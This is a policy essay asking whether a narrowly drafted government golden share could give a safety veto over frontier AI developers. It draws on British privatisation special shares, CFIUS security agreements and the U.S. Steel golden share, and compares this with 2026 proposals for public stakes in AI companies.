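# Could a narrowly scoped golden share give a government a safety veto over AI developers without political control?

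## What a golden share is and what a safety veto would have to do

A golden share, or special share, lets its holder block certain company decisions whatever the other shareholders want. It is often a single share of nominal value. The holder does not run the company and need not own any meaningful part of it. The British government made golden shares familiar in the 1980s, when it kept one in some of the state-owned companies it sold to private investors. In 2025 the US government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel.

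A government could in principle hold such a share in each company that builds the most capable AI systems. The share could carry a safety veto, which is a power to block a company decision only because it creates a defined risk of serious harm. It would be difficult to keep the veto within that limit, because a government that can stop a dangerous product may be tempted to stop other things too.

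### How the share works

The holder's power comes from the company's charter, its founding legal document, which is called the certificate of incorporation in Delaware law and the articles of association in British law. A charter can divide a company's shares into classes with different rights. To create a golden share, the shareholders typically amend the charter to add a class with one share in it, and the company issues that share to the government for a token price. The share normally carries no dividend and no ordinary vote, but the company needs the holder's consent for a list of reserved decisions, which might include selling the company or moving its headquarters abroad.

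British drafters used a legal fiction to make the list binding. Company law already barred changes to the rights of a class of shareholders without that class's consent, so the drafters wrote that every decision on the list would count as a change to the rights of the special share. That share had only one holder, who could therefore block any of these decisions by refusing consent. A decision taken without that consent had no legal effect. The list also has to cover changes to itself, or the other shareholders could vote to delete the clause.

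Suppose a company has a million ordinary shares and one golden share, and its charter requires the golden shareholder's consent to sell its research division. The board agrees to a sale, and the owners of 99% of the ordinary shares approve. The golden shareholder refuses, and the sale fails. The same holder has no say when the board raises prices or dismisses the chief executive, because the charter doesn't require its consent for those decisions. The holder also can't order the company to do anything, such as run an extra test, although it may attach conditions to its consent.

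An equity stake, meaning ordinary ownership of part of a company, works differently from a golden share. A government with 5% of the ordinary shares has a claim on 5% of the profits and usually 5% of the votes, so the other owners can outvote it. Even a very large stake gives limited control over a particular decision. Shareholders in an American company elect directors and vote on mergers and charter changes, but they do not normally vote on whether to put a product on sale. The board and the managers it appoints decide that.

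A board seat gives a government a say in such decisions, but only one vote among several. American company law also requires directors, including any the government nominates, to serve the company and its shareholders. A contract can contain almost any promise the company is willing to make, including one to release nothing without the government's consent. But if the company breaks that promise and releases anyway, the government has to ask a court for damages or, if it acts in time, for an order to stop the release.

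A licensing law forbids an activity to anyone without a licence, and an agency decides who gets one. The law binds every company that carries on the activity, including companies that would never have agreed to it, whereas a golden share binds only the company whose charter contains it.

### The decisions that matter at an AI company

The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known American ones. Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for example by removing its safeguards. Developers usually release a model by keeping the weights on computers they control and letting customers send requests to them, so they can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer can also publish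 the weights for anyone to download, and after that nobody can recall them. Before a release, developers and outside testers run dangerous-capability tests, which measure, for example, how far a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and how well it can pursue a long task without human direction.

The classic golden share is poorly suited to controlling the publication of AI model weights. A court can void a forbidden share sale after the fact, but it cannot undo the release of a file that thousands of strangers have copied. A veto over publication is therefore useful only if the holder can use it before the release.

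The US government already influences model releases without owning a share in the developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI*. The government also forced Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. At the start of July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A safety share would therefore add to the powers and pressures the government already uses, and to offer an advantage it would have to be more precise or more binding than they are.

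### The 2026 proposals for public stakes

The most far-reaching plan for public ownership is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Congress, S. 4825), introduced on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders's office estimated that the payout could begin at more than $1,000 for every American (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

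The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* also describes a seven-member commission that would vote the fund's shares against company decisions it judged harmful to the public and for policies it judged beneficial. The president would nominate the members from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could come from one party. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety and another to a representative of public safety interests. The members would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

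Public safety is thus one goal of five. The commission would be acting within its mandate if it voted against a new model because the model could design a pathogen, or because it would put accountants out of work. Half the votes are enough to defeat any shareholder resolution that needs a majority, but shareholders do not ordinarily vote on model releases. Sanders seems to have seen this problem. In an opinion article before the bill, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board" as well as voting shares. The summary of the bill mentions the voting shares but no board seats.

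Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). If it does not pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it.

OpenAI's idea is much smaller. In April 2026 the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI and could distribute the returns to citizens. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government a 5% stake and that other developers would give similar stakes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised the plan with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. He had also told Sanders that he wanted the public to hold equity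 in AI companies but could not support a 50% stake (Fortune, 2026).

A person familiar with the talks described them to Axios as very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining, and Anthropic had already said it was not discussing equity with the administration. No agreement appears to have followed.

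Trump has endorsed the general idea without settling on a version. On 5 June he spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner with the companies. Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that the size of any stake was unclear. Trump also said that he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on economics. In mid-June eWeek reported that the administration had made no decision, and there is no public sign that it has made one since.

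In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (2026), Wu asks which forms of public ownership share the gains from AI and which strengthen oversight. OpenAI's offer and Trump's remarks are almost entirely about sharing the gains. Any influence over the companies would be a by-product, and perhaps an unwelcome one, since a government that profits from a company has a reason to regulate it gently. Sanders wants both money and influence, but the influence would be general rather than limited to safety. The Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford, argues that elected officials would face pressure to use any such fund's votes for purposes other than financial returns, even if the fund were meant to be passive.

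Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) recommends separating the two goals, arguing that owning large stakes is a poor way to make companies serve the public and is more likely to give the companies influence over the government. A golden share would partly achieve this separation, because it gives the holder a say over specified decisions but no profits to protect.

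### Two meanings of "golden share"

Some American commentators use the term differently. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies "golden share" to a partial equity stake and treats OpenAI's 5% offer as an example. In arguing against the idea, it cites Renault, where the French state prevailed in 2015 by buying more ordinary shares and using double voting rights. The American Action Forum's *AI* likewise refers to "direct equity stakes – or 'golden shares'" in dozens of companies.

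A minority stake and a golden share carry different risks. A 5% shareholder gains when the company's value rises but has no veto, while the holder of a true golden share may have an absolute veto over one decision and no financial interest in the share price. Evidence that minority stakes slow a company down or draw politicians into its business applies to a safety share only to the extent that the harm came from a power to block decisions. R Street's broader worry, that officials with power over a company will use it for political reasons, applies more strongly to a veto than to a 5% vote.

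U.S. Steel is the obvious American model for a true golden share. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentioned it when reporting on the OpenAI talks and said it was unclear whether officials would seek a similar arrangement with AI companies.

### Has anyone proposed a safety-only share?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a golden share, limited to safety decisions, in an AI company. Two plans from June 2026 each contain part of the idea.

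Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the AI programme of a US Senate campaign, would work through company charters, as a golden share does. It would require every frontier developer to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to balance profit against the public interest. Each charter would adopt "First, Do No Harm" as an operating standard, which would bar the company from harming public safety, civil rights or democratic integrity for profit. The plan also calls for democratic control of 50% plus one of the board. Together, the broad duty and the board majority would reach much further than a veto over a short list of decisions.

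Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed giving a regulator the power to block AI systems on safety grounds. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that he called for mandatory third-party audits of frontier systems and for governments to be able to stop those that pose unacceptable risks. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) compared his plan with those of two rivals. Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, which would begin with voluntary reviews and might later control access to the market. Altman has argued for an American-led international forum that would certify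 companies and countries. None of the three plans requires the government to hold a share.

Amodei's plan is the obvious alternative to a safety share because it aims to control the same decisions by statute. Anyone who prefers the share has to explain what a clause in a company's charter would add to such a law.

### Three tests for a safety veto

A safety share has to pass three tests, and failing one is enough to defeat its purpose.

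The charter must describe the decisions subject to the veto clearly enough that the company knows in advance when it needs consent. It must also define what the holder has to find before using the veto. "Unacceptable risk" is too vague, since two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results show one. Proposals for regulation have the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal rules explained how they would override state law in far more detail than it gave on the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing. The charter would have to specify all three in language that a court could apply.

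**Can the holder enforce the veto?** The holder has to learn of a decision before the company carries it out, and be able to stop it while that would still make a difference. If the decision is to publish a model's weights, the holder may have only hours to act. The clause also has to cover attempts to avoid it, such as training the next model in a subsidiary whose charter contains no golden share.

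**Can the rules limit the veto to safety?** A government that can refuse consent can also ask for something in return, including things unrelated to safety. It might delay a release until the developer promised to build a data centre in a particular state, or changed how its chatbot answered questions about the president. According to R Street, the Trump administration has already invoked its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

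## What Britain's special shares were used to stop

British governments issued dozens of special shares from the early 1980s onwards, and ministers had to explain in Parliament how they used these shares. Their answers are good evidence of whether a government with a veto keeps to the purpose it announced.

When Margaret Thatcher's government privatised state-owned companies by selling them on the stock market, a rival or a foreign buyer could acquire them soon afterwards. A special share let ministers sell the whole company and still prevent such a takeover. Treasury papers from November 1988, filed with HM Treasury's *Privatisation of National Engineering Laboratory* (1988), give two justifications for the shares. A "fledgling industry" share protected a newly sold company for a few years and then expired, while a "strategic" share had no expiry date, on the view that the company's ownership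 would always matter. Jaguar's share was temporary and was due to lapse at the end of 1990. The government issued it when it sold the carmaker in August 1984, to prevent unwelcome takeovers "in its formative years as an independent company", according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament.

Ministers disagreed about which companies were strategic. Before the electricity and water sales, the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, wanted permanent shares in every electricity company in England and Wales. Nicholas Ridley, who was responsible for the water companies, would accept shares lasting no more than two years. A Treasury official briefing the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, doubted Parkinson's case for the local distributors. He wrote that their operating licences would already ensure competent management, so "it is not obvious that it matters who owns the company". He relied on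 the licence to control how a company behaved, which left the share to control who owned it. The smaller of the two new generating companies, later called PowerGen, got a permanent share, although the official had asked why it should have permanent protection when its new competitors would have none.

### Terms and numbers

In December 1996 a Treasury minister, Michael Jack, set out the usual terms of the special shares in a written answer in Hansard (1996). Each share had a nominal value of £1. No person, or group acting together, could hold more than 15% of the company, and the board could remove the voting rights from any shares above that limit. Shareholders could change the limit only with the government's written consent. The government could give up the share at any time and get its £1 back.

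A typical special share protected one rule in the company's charter, the 15% limit. Anyone who wanted to buy the company needed a minister's consent to remove it. Some shares, mainly in defence and security companies, could also cover the nationality of the chief executive and other directors, the sale of important assets and total foreign ownership. The share in the airports company BAA, which the European Court of Justice ruled unlawful in 2003, also covered the sale of airports and the winding up of the company. Jack said that none of the shares let the government interfere in the day-to-day running of the business.

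By November 1998 the government had issued 51 special shares and still held 20, according to Hansard (1998). Seventeen of the 20 had no time limit. Most of the time-limited shares had gone by then, including those in the 12 regional electricity companies, which were due to expire on 31 March 1995.

The government doesn't seem to have kept close track of its special shares. In July 1999 The Independent's *Outlook* (1999) reported that the Treasury had trouble remembering how many it owned before settling on 14. Seven months later another Treasury minister, Stephen Timms, listed 25, according to Hansard (2000). He believed that ministers had used their powers only three times in the previous year, each time to approve a restructuring the company had requested, but he couldn't rule out other cases in the time available. This carelessness probably did little harm, because a takeover bid is public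 and the bidder has to ask the government to lift the limit. But a government that was as inattentive with a safety share could miss a model release it was supposed to examine.

### Britoil, 1987–88

The government formed Britoil, an oil company, from the British National Oil Corporation and sold it in 1982. Its special share was unusually strong. If a bidder made a formal offer for more than half of the company's shares, or gained control of that many, the government could call a shareholders' meeting and outvote all the other shareholders on any resolution, as Lawson explained in January 1988 (Hansard, 1988). Lawson had set up the share as energy secretary, and told Parliament in 1982 that it would be a "most formidable deterrent" to any buyer the government considered unacceptable.

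In December 1987, as BP prepared to bid, the Treasury announced that it intended to use the special share to stop any bidder from gaining control of Britoil's board. BP kept buying Britoil shares anyway. By 1 February 1988 the American oil company Atlantic Richfield had agreed to sell BP its 24% holding, which would bring BP to nearly 54%. Lawson now emphasised the word "unacceptable", telling MPs that the special share had always allowed for an acceptable change of control and that whether BP was acceptable would depend on the talks he was about to hold with it (Hansard, 1988).

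Lawson announced the result on 23 February, in a statement printed in Hansard (1988). BP promised to seek an increase of at least 5% in the recoverable reserves of Britoil's North Sea fields. The two companies' combined exploration spending would rise from about £200 million a year to at least £300 million by 1990. BP would manage its British, Norwegian and Irish oil production from Glasgow, move at least 50 senior staff to Scotland and endow research fellowships at Scottish universities. In return, the government would not use the share as long as BP kept its promises. If BP broke them, Lawson said, the government could remove the entire Britoil board.

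The government had used the share as a bargaining threat. John Smith, speaking for the Labour opposition, called the deal "window dressing" and said ministers had promised to keep Britoil independent. Lawson replied that the share had kept foreign buyers out and had won valuable promises from BP. Both men had a point, but the subject of those promises matters more for a safety veto. In January Lawson had told MPs that the location of Britoil's headquarters was a matter for its board. Six weeks later he announced where BP would put its managers. The share's power over who controlled the company had given him influence over where it employed people and how much it drilled, without any change to the share's terms.

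The government redeemed the share in July 1990. Peter Morrison, the energy minister, said that BP had kept its word, and pointed to a 24.5% upgrade in reserves and about 500 extra jobs (Hansard, 1990). Labour's Frank Dobson said the Commons energy committee had recommended keeping the share for the time being and was not convinced that BP had honoured the spirit of its promises on employment. He also complained that BP was counting wells on acreage it had since sold. Morrison answered that BP had guaranteed the drilling of those wells whoever operated them. The dispute was over how to interpret a letter from BP's chairman, and the minister who held the share settled it himself.

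### Jaguar, 1989

Ridley, by then trade and industry secretary, handled Jaguar differently. On 31 October 1989 he told the Commons that he would agree to lift the 15% limit if three-quarters of the votes at a shareholders' meeting supported it. Several large carmakers were interested in Jaguar, and he said speculation about how he would use the share was distorting everyone's decisions.

Bryan Gould, for Labour, asked why Ridley hadn't first used the share to get assurances from the bidders. According to Hansard (1989), Ridley said this would be neither right nor possible. He said the board should judge what was best for the company, and the share would expire in 14 months, so he would have no hold over a bidder who waited. He added that the share had never given any government control over the location of plants, research or new models, and that it would be "quite wrong" to use it for that.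 Ford then offered $2.38 billion for Jaguar, and General Motors declined to compete, saying the price could not be justified, according to Honest John's *Ford to Buy Jaguar for $2.38 Billion* (1989).

The government waived this share and asked for nothing in exchange. The share's approaching expiry made this easier, because it left Ridley with little to bargain with. A narrow veto would need the principle he stated, that a holder should not trade its consent for things outside the veto's purpose. But he was free to ignore that principle, and Lawson, a member of the same government, had made that kind of trade 20 months earlier.

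### National Power and PowerGen, 1996

The clearest case of a minister using special shares to stop a takeover involved National Power, the larger of Britain's two electricity generating companies. On 16 April 1996 Southern Company, an American utility, said it was considering a deal with National Power. On 2 May the trade and industry secretary, Ian Lang, announced that the government would keep its special shares in both generators. Southern acknowledged in its *Release issued regarding National Power* (1996) that this blocked its plan. The bid would have been worth more than £8 billion, according to The Independent's *Lang's hold on golden shares stuns generators*, and National Power's share price fell by 32p to 527p.

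Southern had not yet made a formal offer. Lang never had to refuse consent, because saying he would keep the share was enough to deter Southern.

Lang's stated reason was that the electricity market was not yet fully competitive, and he wanted the two generators to remain independent until it was. Southern thought its deal would have increased competition. *Southern made power sale offer* (Harrison, 1996) reported that the company had been prepared to sell up to a third of National Power's generating capacity, and that Lang refused to meet its executives. Lang and Southern made no bargain like the one over Britoil.

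Britain already had public bodies to judge competition. The electricity regulator had warned two days earlier that he would oppose the takeover, because Southern already owned a regional electricity company. If Lang had left the decision to the regulator and the merger authorities, someone would have had to examine Southern's offer to sell power stations and explain why it was inadequate. The share let Lang block the takeover without this. The share also had no time limit. The Treasury's 1988 scheme had meant such shares for companies of lasting strategic importance, but Lang was using this one to deal with a temporary weakness in the market. His reason may have been good, but analysts quoted at the time couldn't follow it, and the share's terms didn't require him to make it clearer.

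### Could ministers have said in advance when they would use the shares?

In January 1995 an MP asked the government when it would use its special shares. Sir George Young, a Treasury minister, replied that the shares' terms varied and that "it is not possible to define in advance the circumstances" (Hansard, 1995). Other ministers had taken the same position, including Ridley, who said in December 1989 that each decision depended on the company's particular circumstances (Hansard, 1989).

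A narrow safety veto has to define in advance when the holder may refuse, which is impossible if Young was right about vetoes in general. But he was describing shares that set no conditions for refusing consent. The charters specified which decisions needed consent, such as lifting the 15% limit, without specifying what the minister had to find before refusing it. Ministers supplied the reasons afterwards, so they could use the same kind of share to serve Scottish employment in 1988 and electricity competition in 1996.

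Lawmakers can define the grounds for a decision without predicting which cases will meet them. A building inspector doesn't know in advance which buildings will be unsafe, but regulations specify what he must find before he closes one. A charter could likewise allow the share's holder to block the release of an AI model only after finding that the model gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon.

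Young's answer is stronger for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. If the share's terms list only known dangers, the holder can't use it against a new one. Adding "or any comparable risk" gives the holder back some of the discretion that British ministers had. Any safety share will have one of these drawbacks, or some of each.

### The surviving shares and the 2021 Act

The government still holds special shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, and both protect British control. At BAE Systems, no foreign person or group may have more than 15% of the votes, and the chief executive, any executive chair and most of the directors must be British. The company cannot change these rules without the government's consent, according to BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The government may attend shareholders' meetings and speak about its share, but it cannot vote.

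Rolls-Royce has a similar 15% limit on individual foreign holdings. It also needs the government's consent to sell all or a material part of either its nuclear propulsion business or the group's total assets, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The nuclear clause is the closest of these terms to a safety veto, because it singles out a dangerous technology. But it controls who may own the reactor business, while nuclear regulators and site licences govern how safely the company handles nuclear material.

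Britain has continued to create such shares. In 2016 the government said it would take one in every future nuclear power project, according to The Construction Index's *Government to take golden share in future nuclear new build projects* (2016). At the same time it said it would review its powers over foreign ownership of critical infrastructure. In December 2024 ministers let the Czech businessman Daniel Křetínský buy Royal Mail's parent company on terms that included a government golden share in Royal Mail, covering its ownership, headquarters and tax residence.

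Britain now screens takeovers for national security risks mainly through the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022, rather than through special shares. The Act requires a buyer to get government approval before acquiring more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields. There were 17 of these when the Act took effect, including defence, energy, civil nuclear power and artificial intelligence. A purchase made without the required approval is void. Ministers can also examine other deals, including smaller stakes that give the buyer material influence and purchases of assets such as intellectual property. They can block a deal, reverse it or attach conditions.

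Unlike the old special shares, the Act specifies a ground for intervening. Before making a final order, the minister must be satisfied that, more likely than not, the deal has created a risk to national security or would create one if it went ahead. The minister must also reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate to deal with that risk. The affected companies can ask a court to review the decision. Under these rules, Lang could not have blocked Southern for the reason he gave, because weak competition is not a security risk. Lawson could have attached conditions to BP's purchase of Britoil, but he would have struggled to show that research fellowships in Scotland were necessary for national security. The Act leaves "national security" undefined, but it still limits ministers more tightly than the special shares did.

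The special shares in the two defence companies still have some uses that the Act does not cover. Their 15% limits apply well below the Act's threshold for compulsory approval, and the Act has no standing rule about directors' nationality. Several of BAE Systems' submarine contracts also let the Ministry of Defence object to a change of control on national security grounds. The change may not then proceed until the company has reached agreement with the ministry, which can terminate the contract at once if the company goes ahead regardless.

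Even in the 1980s, general merger law could do some of what special shares did. After the government sold its remaining BP shares in 1987, the Kuwait Investment Office built up a large holding in the company. The government had no special share in BP, but it accepted the Monopolies and Mergers Commission's recommendation that the office cut its holding to 9.9%. When an MP asked why the government had not taken a special share, Norman Lamont, then a Treasury minister, said this would have been inappropriate for a long-established company that had "always been in the private sector" (Hansard, 1988). No frontier developer would qualify by that standard. British ministers could write a special share into a company's charter because they owned the company and were about to sell it. A government that wants one in an AI developer has to get it from private shareholders.

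### Ownership and conduct

Politicians asked ministers to use special shares to influence how companies behaved. In January 1990 an MP reminded Ridley that a trade minister had once said British Steel's share would protect against the rundown of its capacity, and pressed him to support new investment in Scottish steel. Ridley replied that he wanted to let the company decide where to invest (Hansard, 1990). Apart from BP's promises over Britoil, these cases include no example of a British minister using a special share to change what a company produced or how it operated.

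A British-style special share could therefore be adapted fairly directly to control who buys a frontier developer. A clause like the one for Rolls-Royce might also let the government control the sale of a particularly dangerous asset, such as a model's weights. In Britain, the 2021 Act already covers much of this, but it is designed for acquisitions and gives ministers no obvious power to stop a developer from releasing its own model to the public.

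A veto over releases would also demand much more of its holder. A minister with a special share in a defence company may go years without having to make a decision, and when someone proposes a takeover, he can read about it in the press and take advice for weeks. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, and the evidence about each one is technical and held mostly by the developer. The holder would have to judge every release, including the ones it allowed.

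## The U.S. Steel share and earlier American security agreements

British ministers used special shares mainly to control who owned a company, while American officials have used their power over foreign ownership to influence how companies operate. A foreign buyer often needs government clearance, and officials can demand a say over the company's suppliers, managers or factories in return. Until 2025 they secured such conditions by contract, but at U.S. Steel they also obtained a share and a clause in the company's charter.

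### Clearing foreign acquisitions on conditions

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign acquisitions of American businesses under Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. The buyer and the target company usually submit the deal. If the committee finds a threat to national security, it can clear the deal on conditions that reduce the threat, or refer it to the president, who can prohibit it. Section 721 offers the government no direct route to a share in an American-owned AI developer.

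The conditions go into a national security agreement, a contract between the companies and the government. About 20% of the separate deals that companies submitted in 2023 ended in conditional approval, according to a client note from the law firm Cravath, *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel's Proposed Acquisition* (2025). Companies often have to put American citizens in key posts or accept a government-approved director. When the committee is worried about a loss of production capacity, it routinely requires companies to consult the government before closing a plant, and reserves certain rights for the government if they want to go ahead. The government can fine a company or pursue other remedies after the company breaks its agreement.

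Section 721 allows all this only where a deal threatens national security, but that limit is weak. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the president may take into account any factor he considers appropriate and that courts cannot review his finding that a threat exists. Courts can in principle examine the terms of an agreement, which must resolve the security concern, but the executive branch defines that concern, so it can usually defend the terms. Companies can still challenge the fairness of the process. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* that the government must at least tell a company of the official action, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to rebut that evidence.

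Stephen Heifetz, a former national security official who worked on CFIUS reviews, concludes in *The Nippon-U.S. Steel Deal, a Golden Share, and Magic Beans* that the committee can require virtually any condition in virtually any deal by invoking national security. Britain's 2021 Act places stricter limits on the government, with a test of necessity and court review.

### SoftBank and Sprint, 2013

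Officials have sometimes used this wide authority to take a narrow power. In 2013 the Japanese company SoftBank wanted to buy 70% of Sprint, an American mobile network, for $20.1 billion (Associated Press, 2013). Sprint was buying the rest of Clearwire, a smaller network that used some base stations from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. American officials suspected Huawei of working with the Chinese government and feared its equipment would let China spy on American citizens and the government agencies that used Sprint's network.

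The national security agreement gave the government a continuing right to "review and approve" certain equipment vendors for both networks, according to Fox Business' *Sprint, SoftBank Ink Key Security Pact With U.S. Amid China Jitters*. The right also covered some managed service providers, outside firms that run parts of a network for its owner. The government could also order Sprint, once, to remove certain equipment from Clearwire's network. eWeek's *Sprint, Softbank Enter National Security Agreement, Move on to FCC* gave the end of 2016 as the removal deadline. A security director, subject to government approval, would sit on Sprint's board and oversee compliance, according to Next TV's *SoftBank/Sprint Deal Clears CFIUS Review*.

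These powers were narrow but potentially expensive. The Wall Street Journal had reported that replacing the Huawei equipment could cost Sprint about $1 billion. eWeek's *Sprint-SoftBank Merger Approval by CFIUS Poses New Obstacle to Dish Bid* described the approval of suppliers as unusual but not unprecedented, because the government had put similar requirements on other companies.

The Sprint agreement is closer to a safety veto than most British special shares were. It gave the government control over an operating decision, the choice of supplier, to address one identifiable danger. As the press described it, the agreement gave officials no say over Sprint's prices, staff or headquarters location.

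Officials could still have abused the power by delaying approval of a supplier until Sprint agreed to something unrelated. Their leverage would have been limited, though, because a network operator can often buy from someone else. An AI developer has no substitute for a new model that is awaiting approval. A veto over model releases could therefore give its holder far more leverage than the veto over Sprint's suppliers, even if it were written just as narrowly.

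The Sprint case was also unusually visible. CFIUS does not discuss its cases in public, and according to Lawfare, the first assurance that Sprint's network would contain no Huawei equipment came from Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. Outsiders who don't know a veto's terms can't easily judge whether officials have used it only for its intended purpose.

### How U.S. Steel came to issue a golden share

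Nippon Steel announced in December 2023 that it would buy U.S. Steel for $55 a share, about 40% above the market price. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale, and so did Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump during the 2024 presidential campaign. U.S. Steel has its headquarters in Pennsylvania, the most contested state in that election.

In a December 2024 letter to U.S. Steel, the committee warned that Nippon Steel, which has plants in many countries, might later make decisions that reduced American steelmaking capacity. Its member agencies could not agree on whether conditions would address this risk, and they referred the case to Biden, who prohibited the deal on 3 January 2025. The companies sued, alleging that his decision was political. They had already offered the government considerable influence. In September 2024, Nippon Steel had pledged that most of U.S. Steel's directors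 would be American, according to a Reuters report in The Sun.

In April 2025 Trump ordered the committee to review the purchase again. No president had previously reopened a case that a predecessor had closed (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025, *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*). On 13 June Trump repeated Biden's finding that the purchase might threaten national security, but decided that conditions could reduce the threat enough. His order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (White House, 2025), prohibits the deal unless the companies sign a national security agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter". A serious breach could therefore lead to a fine and put the whole merger at risk. The purchase closed on 18 June for nearly $15 billion.

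The full agreement is not public, but the companies have published its main terms, many of which were familiar from earlier cases. U.S. Steel must remain an American corporation, with an American chief executive and a majority of American citizens on its board (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). Three independent directors form a Government Security Committee, which supervises compliance and reports to both the board and the government.

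The U.S. Steel agreement had two new terms, requiring Nippon Steel to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028 and U.S. Steel to issue the government a golden share. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's foreign-investment reviews, told S&P Global (2025) that he knew of no earlier agreement requiring capital spending and no company that had issued stock to the U.S. government. Cooley and colleagues saw nothing to stop the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States from demanding a golden share in later deals.

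### The charter's terms

The golden share is a single share of Class G preferred stock. The holder cannot transfer it, receives no dividends and has no ordinary vote, but may appoint and remove one director. Lutnick described it as perpetual.

The consent rules appeared in Article VI of the charter that U.S. Steel filed in June 2025. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the article. Without written consent, the company may not:

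- amend its charter, except as the national security agreement provides;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal domicile outside the United States;
- reduce, waive or delay the investments it has promised, provided it gets the necessary permits quickly;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City Works before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, except for a "Temporary Idling" or because of events beyond its control;
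- depart from the recommendations of the Treasury and Commerce departments on trade actions;
- make a material acquisition of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
- let its average spot price over six months fall below 85% of a market benchmark;
- accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, with exceptions for commercial loans from state lenders and for research in Japan;
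- cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030;
- make material changes to its sourcing of raw materials and steel in the United States, unless these are meant to benefit the company, its operations or its customers.

The companies' own summary of the government's rights also includes the transfer of production or jobs abroad.

Under the U.S. Steel share, an act taken without the required consent is "null and void", whereas if a company breaches an ordinary national security agreement, the government is left to penalise it afterwards. The clause works better against a merger than against a plant closure, because voiding a closure does not restart the plant.

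Much of the list is precise. A manager can work out whether a price is below 85% of a published index, or whether a plant sale will happen before June 2035. The charter therefore meets part of the first test for a safety veto, because the company can usually tell in advance when it needs consent. But Article VI, like the British special shares, does not require the holder to make any finding before refusing consent. The government made one national security finding, about the acquisition as a whole, and does not have to make another about a particular price cut or plant closure.

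Some of the items have little to do with the security finding. Heifetz considers a veto over moving facilities overseas ordinary, but he sees no national security value in protecting salaries or in keeping the headquarters from moving from Pittsburgh to another American city. The price floor is even stranger, because barring the company from selling cheaply protects rival steelmakers at customers' expense. An analyst at S&P Global expected the floor to have little effect, since U.S. Steel sold much of its output at fixed or index-linked prices.

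Lawyers disagree about how new the arrangement was. Plotinsky thought it was not that different from what the committee often does, and *Tools of Statecraft* makes the same argument, citing earlier agreements with similar terms. Cravath's lawyers saw a significant departure. They wrote that earlier vetoes covered a limited set of actions directly related to production capacity or supply chains, while this one appeared to cover a broad range of corporate activities. The two views are compatible because officials had used many of the individual conditions before, but had not put so many unrelated ones into a company's charter with an open right of refusal.

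### Trump's name in the charter

Article VI also requires that consent come from Trump or someone he designates while "Donald J. Trump is serving as President", and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. Asked about this, the White House said the power belonged to "whoever the president is", but the charter's wording is specific to Trump, as the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* pointed out.

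Heifetz dismissed the clause as a rhetorical flourish because the agencies on the committee report to the president anyway. He is probably right that a determined president could get his way under either version. The procedure would still differ, because two departments have to agree and act through their officials, while Trump can consent or refuse alone.

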